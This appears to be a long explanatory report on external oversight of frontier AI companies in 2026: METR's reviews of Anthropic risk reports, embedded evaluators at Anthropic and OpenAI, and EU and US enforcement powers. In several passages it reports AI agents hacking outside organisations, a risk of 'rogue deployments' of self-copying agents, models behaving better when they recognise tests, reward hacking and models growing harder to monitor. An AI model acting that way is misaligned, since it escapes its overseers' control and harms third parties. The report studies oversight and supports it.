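A review of a risk report tests the company's reasoning. METR has published several such reviews since October 2025, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether two Claude models might secretly work against their users. METR's reviews of the February and August 2026 reports show what the method can achieve and how much it depends on access.

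In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It reasoned that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company and so could not automate AI research. It treated AI research as an early indicator for more dangerous fields, such as weapons research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

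METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found significant problems with this argument. The survey's most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

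Five employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their views, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never answered the question directly, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR also thought the follow-up messages could have pressured staff to give safer answers, although it saw no sign that they had done so here.

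METR objected more broadly that AI could be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. If models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously while people still chose the direction. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The outside evidence made the conclusion more believable, but it could not have justified releasing the model, because a record of public use builds up only after release, and never for a model that a company keeps for itself.

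METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, so it wrote a second version of the review that assumed the correction. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. The process was slow. METR began its official review on 6 March and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

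According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's next report covered stronger models, including an internal one that appeared to be more powerful than any the company sold. Anthropic raised its August estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. This structure makes it easier for a reviewer to identify which step fails.

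Anthropic had also changed its threshold for AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company now crosses it when capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. This definition fits METR's earlier objection better, because a company can cross the threshold while people still direct the research.

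In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

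The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out its uncertainty. That uncertainty was the most important part of the estimate, because nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Without it, public readers could not tell that the company thought it might already have crossed its own threshold. If the Illinois audits had been in force, an auditor might have had to decide whether this omission was materially misleading.

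In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that the company had crossed the early-warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in documents published the same week for its planned stock market listing.

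METR could not have reached this verdict from the public report or by testing a model, because the evidence about research speed was in the company's own records. Its reviewers had much less information about another section of the same August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report and describes the review as "relatively lightweight".

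Deeper access also made METR's work harder for others to check. Anyone can read its criticism of the February survey and decide whether it is fair. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must rely much more on METR's judgement.

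### Testing the model itself

Independent testers often rely on the company's account of what a model can do, although in principle they don't need to trust it. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic provided ten business days of access with the model's written reasoning visible. METR tried a small number of tasks, including an open-ended research project, but based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

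Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models with systemic risk. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the Code's risk assessment. They can also skip it if they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint one. They must then explain in the model report why no outside evaluator took part. Since qualified evaluators are scarce, companies may use the second exception often.

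After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model. But the Code does not require an outside compliance audit. Each company assesses for itself whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework, and sends the result to the AI Office.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR often rates a model by how long the hardest tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. The Decoder reported that these measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, because METR has too few tasks that long, and that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to pass this point. The tests could still detect a much more capable model, but could not measure its abilities precisely.

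Good behaviour is harder to test than ability, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. A short test can also miss rare events. Anthropic found the four break-ins by searching more transcripts than an outside tester would probably produce in ten days.

### What financial auditors have that AI reviewers lack

The accord's structure is modeled on financial control, but financial auditors have rules and institutions that AI reviewers mostly lack. Accounting standards define revenue, debt and profit, so an auditor and a company usually agree on what a figure should mean. The auditor can compare a sale with its invoice or ask a bank to confirm a balance. Auditing standards set out how much checking is enough, and investors or regulators can take a careless auditor to court.

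Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that plans for auditing AI companies have advanced faster than the science. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a company's alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Even "very low" risk has no agreed numerical meaning, so a reviewer and a company can use the phrase to mean different probabilities.

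Illinois tells its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few exist for this work. Deutscher mentions one early attempt to set them, an audit framework that the startup AIUC released in 2025 after taking advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large firms. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence, because a field cannot develop standards if outsiders must rely on judgements they cannot examine. Publishing more evidence conflicts with the companies' wish to keep their research methods from competitors.

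The parallel with finance works best for compliance audits. Whether staff ran a promised test before release is a factual question that an auditor can usually answer from records. The parallel works less well for risk reports, where the reviewer must judge a forecast. Legal liability would also suit compliance audits better than risk reports. A court could reasonably penalise an auditor who never opened the records, but a nonprofit might refuse to review risk reports at all if it had to pay for every catastrophe it failed to predict.

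Even a sound financial audit does not show that a company is safe. KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts two weeks before the bank failed. The market value of the bank's bonds had fallen sharply, but accounting rules let it record those it planned to keep at roughly their purchase price. The notes to the accounts gave the market value, but KPMG's job was to judge whether the accounts were fair, not whether depositors might suddenly withdraw their money. An AI company could likewise pass a compliance audit shortly before a disaster that its framework did not cover.

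### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Illinois law, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the company can still hire a different auditor the following year. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors may be lenient with large clients they want to keep, and that small audit firms depend most on each client. The problem could be especially serious in AI because there are only a few frontier developers to audit.

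Reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict, because companies want an auditor whose approval means something. Arthur Andersen had a strong reputation when it audited Enron, but Enron also paid it millions for consulting. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a reviewer that sells the company no other services, not even model evaluations. Anthropic says that its evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to return, so it is still under some pressure to be lenient.

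Companies could give the board's independent committee the power to hire and dismiss the auditor, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for financial audits. A multi-year contract would make it harder to replace an auditor after one unfavorable report. Both measures would weaken managers' control over the auditor, but the company would still choose who examined it.

A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors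 reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

This is strong evidence that the way auditors get their work affects what they report. But the experiment changed several things at once, including having second inspectors measure the smoke from chimneys again. That check would be difficult to copy for judgements about catastrophic risk, which nobody can verify so directly. Assigning auditors would therefore probably improve compliance audits more than reviews of risk reports.

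Illinois already has a way to collect the money, since it will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law. Finding enough auditors would be harder. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few candidates will qualify at first, because accountants may not know enough about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. A regulator that assigned auditors in 2028 might have only a handful to choose from, and some might already work with the companies they would audit.

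## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Auditors who read a company's documents and testers who receive its finished model see only what the company sends them. In 2026, outside evaluators began working inside AI companies, where they could examine training records, try unreleased models and question staff. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this on very different terms, and both can withhold some of the evaluators' findings from the public.

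### Why evaluators want to work on site

A company saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst problems, because the company may have already used the model internally for months. In that time, a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could have started running copies of itself without permission or tampered with the training of its successor.

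Testing a finished model also reveals little about the company around it. According to Apollo Research, many risks depend as much on procedures as on the model, including whether monitoring covers every place the model runs and how staff respond when it behaves strangely. An evaluator inside the company can observe these procedures, which an outside tester cannot, and can also compare test results with records of the model's everyday work to check whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

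Apollo Research cites the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development than any final test. The example is strong because OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack, so it would have had no reason to send testers a final checkpoint. But an embedded evaluator might not have prevented the attack, and could have misjudged the warning signs in May as OpenAI's own staff did. Apollo Research also has an interest in the conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument.

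### METR's pilot at four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the agents they were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR combined this with published documents, its own tests of public models, and the findings of a separate exercise in which a red team (a group that imitates attackers) worked inside Anthropic.

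METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considered this an improvement because earlier agreements had required it to submit some reports for approval.

METR sorted its evidence into means (which harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected agents to become substantially more capable of this within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

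The pilot assessed each company over a period of time, whereas most outside testing had assessed models when they were released. The pilot's approach is therefore better suited to models that a company never releases.

METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave without the public learning that it had taken part, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also remove or anonymise such information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

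METR needs good relations with the companies, and it admits that this influenced its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to trust. But a lack of criticism from METR does not necessarily mean that a company did well.

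### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman each promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. The company gave six METR employees equipment and workspace but kept the right to require redaction of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

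OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. It will look at training, tests and internal use, and at whether a model's written reasoning would reveal such an attempt.
- METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
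- Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six from Apollo Research; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
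| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce, from early December |
| Scope | Models, training and safety practices across the company | One agreed subject for each assessor |
| Systems | Almost the same as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, checkpoints, test results and monitoring records |
| Staff | Direct conversations with employees | For Apollo Research, employees OpenAI has approved in advance; OpenAI must be told about others |
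| Payment | None, but free use of models | None for Transluce; OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |
| Conflict rules | No shares in Anthropic; no financial or operational dependence on it | Disclosure of conflicts; cooling-off periods |
| Disputes | METR can tell the public that Anthropic redacted material | Transluce can appeal to executives, then to a board committee |
| Redaction | Any non-public information, in the November assessment | Confidential information, but for Apollo Research not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
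| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, since no law obliges it to continue | The pilots expire; any extension needs OpenAI's agreement |

### Criticism of OpenAI's narrower access

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* itself describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, at least one internal, along with selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

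Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public cannot test for itself. If Transluce found something alarming in such a model, it could report it in full to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list, so an engineer with a concern may be unable to discuss it with Apollo Research without the company knowing. That could discourage staff from speaking, especially since OpenAI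 dismissed three safety researchers in October over their handling of sensitive information. The three dispute the company's account.

Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company block publication of a true but awkward remark that Apollo Research cannot establish independently. Apollo Research could then say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and describes them as essential to the agreement.

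*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the earlier, much stronger pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but helping a company debug its training is different from judging the company.

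Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, replied that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and intends to follow up with broader access in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

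Standards are lacking, as Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But this does not fully explain OpenAI's caution, because Anthropic had no standards to follow either when it gave METR broader access a month earlier. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI approved and declined. By early 2027, this record may be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than anything the company has announced.

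### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

Evaluators with inside access have so far produced one major public finding, METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use. METR mostly used them to analyse data.

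Anthropic gave METR figures on the main stages of training and the computing power each one used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI was helping its researchers, and forecasts for a future model. METR also reviewed staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic announced employee-like access after nine of the assessment's eleven weeks had passed, so the assessment is only a partial test of the new arrangement.

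The main published measurement of Anthropic's rate of progress uses the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number for each model. METR estimated that these numbers rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on METR's choices. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

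METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks with clear answers. Models may be improving more slowly at the less clearly defined work that takes up much of a researcher's day.

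METR's access to internal data affected this result. Mowshowitz (2026) comments on the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), explaining that someone who looked only at released models could see steady progress with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived. The unreleased models rule out that reading. Including the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

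METR was less sure about the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, could not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks 80% is too high. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. If AI doubles only the labour, research speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. But a company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to give them more computing power. If computing power also doubles, research becomes twice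 as fast, and part of the gain comes from the extra computing power.

Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the speed-up then falls below half, and argues that this result does not depend on the exact equation. The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit, because the company adds computing power in response to what AI has made possible. It still matters for regulation, because the more research depends on computing power, the more a government could slow it by restricting that power.

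### What METR could not publish

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Readers cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them. According to Anthropic, the purpose of the redactions was to withhold confidential details that might help competing developers move faster.

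METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. The assessment begins with a summary of the redactions. A later table lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and notes in the text describe other gaps. METR could not always describe a redaction clearly without revealing the redacted information. It also cautions readers against assuming that the missing evidence would settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

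Because of this right, readers know that METR saw evidence they cannot see, and can decide how far to trust its judgement. Without it, they might have mistaken the benchmark scores for METR's whole case and concluded that METR was claiming more than its evidence supported, or that Anthropic had been more open than it was. The right also gives a company some reason to redact less, since a long list of missing evidence attracts attention.

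Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. The company declined on 4 December because the report contained commercially sensitive material. In a reply the same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that there was a case for keeping this material from the public, but not from a parliamentary committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. METR's disclosure made this request much easier, because the committee knew from it that Anthropic had removed important evidence.

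Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a description of the gaps, and that the companies should publish as much of theirs as possible too. This would help AI companies learn from one another. Competitors find it hard to share detailed information privately, for legal and social reasons, so they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public reports. These reports are usually too vague for another company to copy a method and see whether it works.

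Open evidence would also let scientists outside the industry help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company employees from faster progress, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed. Finally, open evidence would let people judge the evaluators' work. If an evaluator published only a verdict, outsiders could hardly tell whether it had investigated well or had just been friendly to the company.

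Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but left out its prompts and code, yet Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as the report's writers. The November assessment is much further from this ideal.

Anthropic says it keeps some information private because malicious actors could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The reason it gave for the November redactions is harder to classify, because hiding faster research methods protects Anthropic's lead, but publishing them could speed up the whole industry, which Amodei says he wants to slow down. Byrne's letter says the explanation reinforces concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

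Companies also have to consider how well an evaluator protects their secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models, and others later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that no sensitive information was exposed. An evaluator that kept several AI companies' secrets on its own computers would be an attractive target, which is a good reason for evaluators to work on company-provided devices.

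These concerns apply more to some kinds of evidence than others. A company could probably publish a good deal about how it responds to misbehaving agents without helping competitors build better models. Evidence about research speed is harder to publish safely, because figures that show how fast a company is moving may also reveal its methods.

### How far embedded evaluators resemble bank examiners

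When Anthropic announced METR's access in October, it repeated Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors. Their daily work is similar. Both have desks in the company, read internal records and ask staff to explain them, so they can notice a problem while the company is still deciding what to do about it.

The comparison is weaker on authority. As Karpf objected, METR has no government penalties behind it. It also works at Anthropic only because the company allows it to, whereas a bank cannot turn its examiners away.

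METR publishes what it can, but the redacted evidence stays with the company, and no government agency automatically receives it. Byrne had to ask Anthropic for the full report as a favour, which a bank supervisor would never need to do. However, the public could read METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report within months, whereas supervisors' criticism of SVB stayed secret until the bank failed.

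Examiners also have standard ratings, so a different team could examine the same bank and compare results. Embedded evaluators mostly decide for themselves how to investigate. When Anthropic announced its arrangement, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### METR's independence

The harshest criticism of the comparison came four days after Amodei made it, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which answers its title question "No". Its most serious objection concerns the strong social ties that METR had disclosed between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. METR had also disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from a case like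 this, and suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result.

METR's work since then provides some evidence against this objection. In November it concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold that the company said it had not reached, and it announced prominently that Anthropic had withheld most of the best evidence. An evaluator trying to please its friends would have been unlikely to do either. But readers cannot tell from two critical reports what METR chose to leave out, and METR admitted after the four-company pilot that its relationships with companies had affected some of its decisions. A public review of conflicts would still be useful, and would do METR little harm if Gyges is wrong.

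Gyges also doubts that METR has enough people. It had about 35 employees in September, only some of whom evaluated models, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR had announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it can afford to hire, but finding people with the right skills will take longer. The November assessment shows that a small team can answer one well-chosen question, but six people cannot watch everything at a company of Anthropic's size.

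Gyges also criticises METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR uses the tokens for research and could not test models without them, which weakens the objection, but it does depend on the companies to keep supplying them. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. This indirect link gives Anthropic no obvious way to punish METR for a bad review, but some of METR's backers would profit if Anthropic did well.

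Accenture's money comes more directly from the company it evaluates. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. That could ease the shortage of people, but it would also make Accenture far more dependent on Anthropic than METR is.

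Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges ranks this below the other objections, but nothing METR has done since can answer it. METR has previously said that it did not mean to present its work as auditing or meaningful oversight, a more modest description than Amodei's. Anthropic could address part of the objection without a new law by giving METR the kind of multi-year contract that would protect an auditor.

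## What an oversight body can do with what it learns

A longer contract would protect METR's access to Anthropic, but METR still could not make the company change anything. The European Commission has the widest range of powers among the bodies that can force changes, up to taking a model off the market. In the United States, two federal agencies acted in 2026 under older laws on exports and consumer protection.

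| Response, from mild to severe | Who can use it | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the provider must answer | European Commission, through its AI Office; US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Both have questioned OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Public criticism | Public bodies, within confidentiality rules; private evaluators, within their contracts | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
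| Required correction | European Commission; the FTC, through a settlement or order | No known example |
| Fines | European Commission; courts in California and New York, if the attorney general sues | No known example |
| Restrictions on a model | European Commission; US Commerce Department, through export licences | Commerce's June order to Anthropic |
| Withdrawal | European Commission | No formal example, but Anthropic switched off two models to comply with the June order |

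### What the EU can order

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, a year after providers' duties took effect. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. First, the AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The provider must then give them access, even to source code. Finally, the Office can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

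The European Commission's online text of *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of a provider's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies whether it broke the Act's rules, gave misleading information, refused access to a model or ignored an order. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the article contains no such limit. A lower maximum for withholding would give a company a reason to hide a serious violation and risk only the smaller fine.

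Providers also have rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines for a misleading answer. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, had asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection for models during evaluations. The final procedure, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises, gives companies access to the Commission's file and protects confidential information.

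### How the EU has used its powers

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks with providers and to use its formal powers only when those are not enough. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these technical dialogues the "first tool of choice".

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but only some of the leading developers received questions about safety. The Commission asked these developers how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they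 monitored models after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Foo (2026) had reported in July that both companies briefed the Commission before the incidents became public. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. The AI Office could make a formal demand, whereas an evaluator working under a contract would have had to accept the documents or complain publicly.

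Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In late November it was still gathering information.

A slow start does not show that the Commission is unwilling to go further. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of gaining similar powers over online platforms, but imposed no fines under them in the first year. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several advocacy groups urge the Commission to use evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. They also call for more capacity to check what providers declare about themselves.

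Two obstacles could stop the AI Office from acting on the answers. The first is staffing, since only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026, according to Agence Europe. The second is the Act's exemption for pre-market tests. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026), so the Commission could argue that a test stops being exempt once an agent escapes and attacks real systems. A company could reply that it never intended a real-world test. The Court of Justice may have to decide, because it can review any decision the Commission takes under the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*).

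### Penalties in California and New York

Neither California's nor New York's AI office can order a company to change or withdraw a model. The main sanction in both laws is a civil penalty, which the attorney general must go to court to get. California's law allows up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. New York's allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026).

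The penalties cover missing filings, unreported incidents and false statements. Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their safety frameworks. Without this ban, a company could file every document on time but include reassuring claims that its staff knew were wrong.

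New York's Department of Financial Services can impose one kind of penalty itself. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. At that rate, a company would owe $1 million after almost three years.

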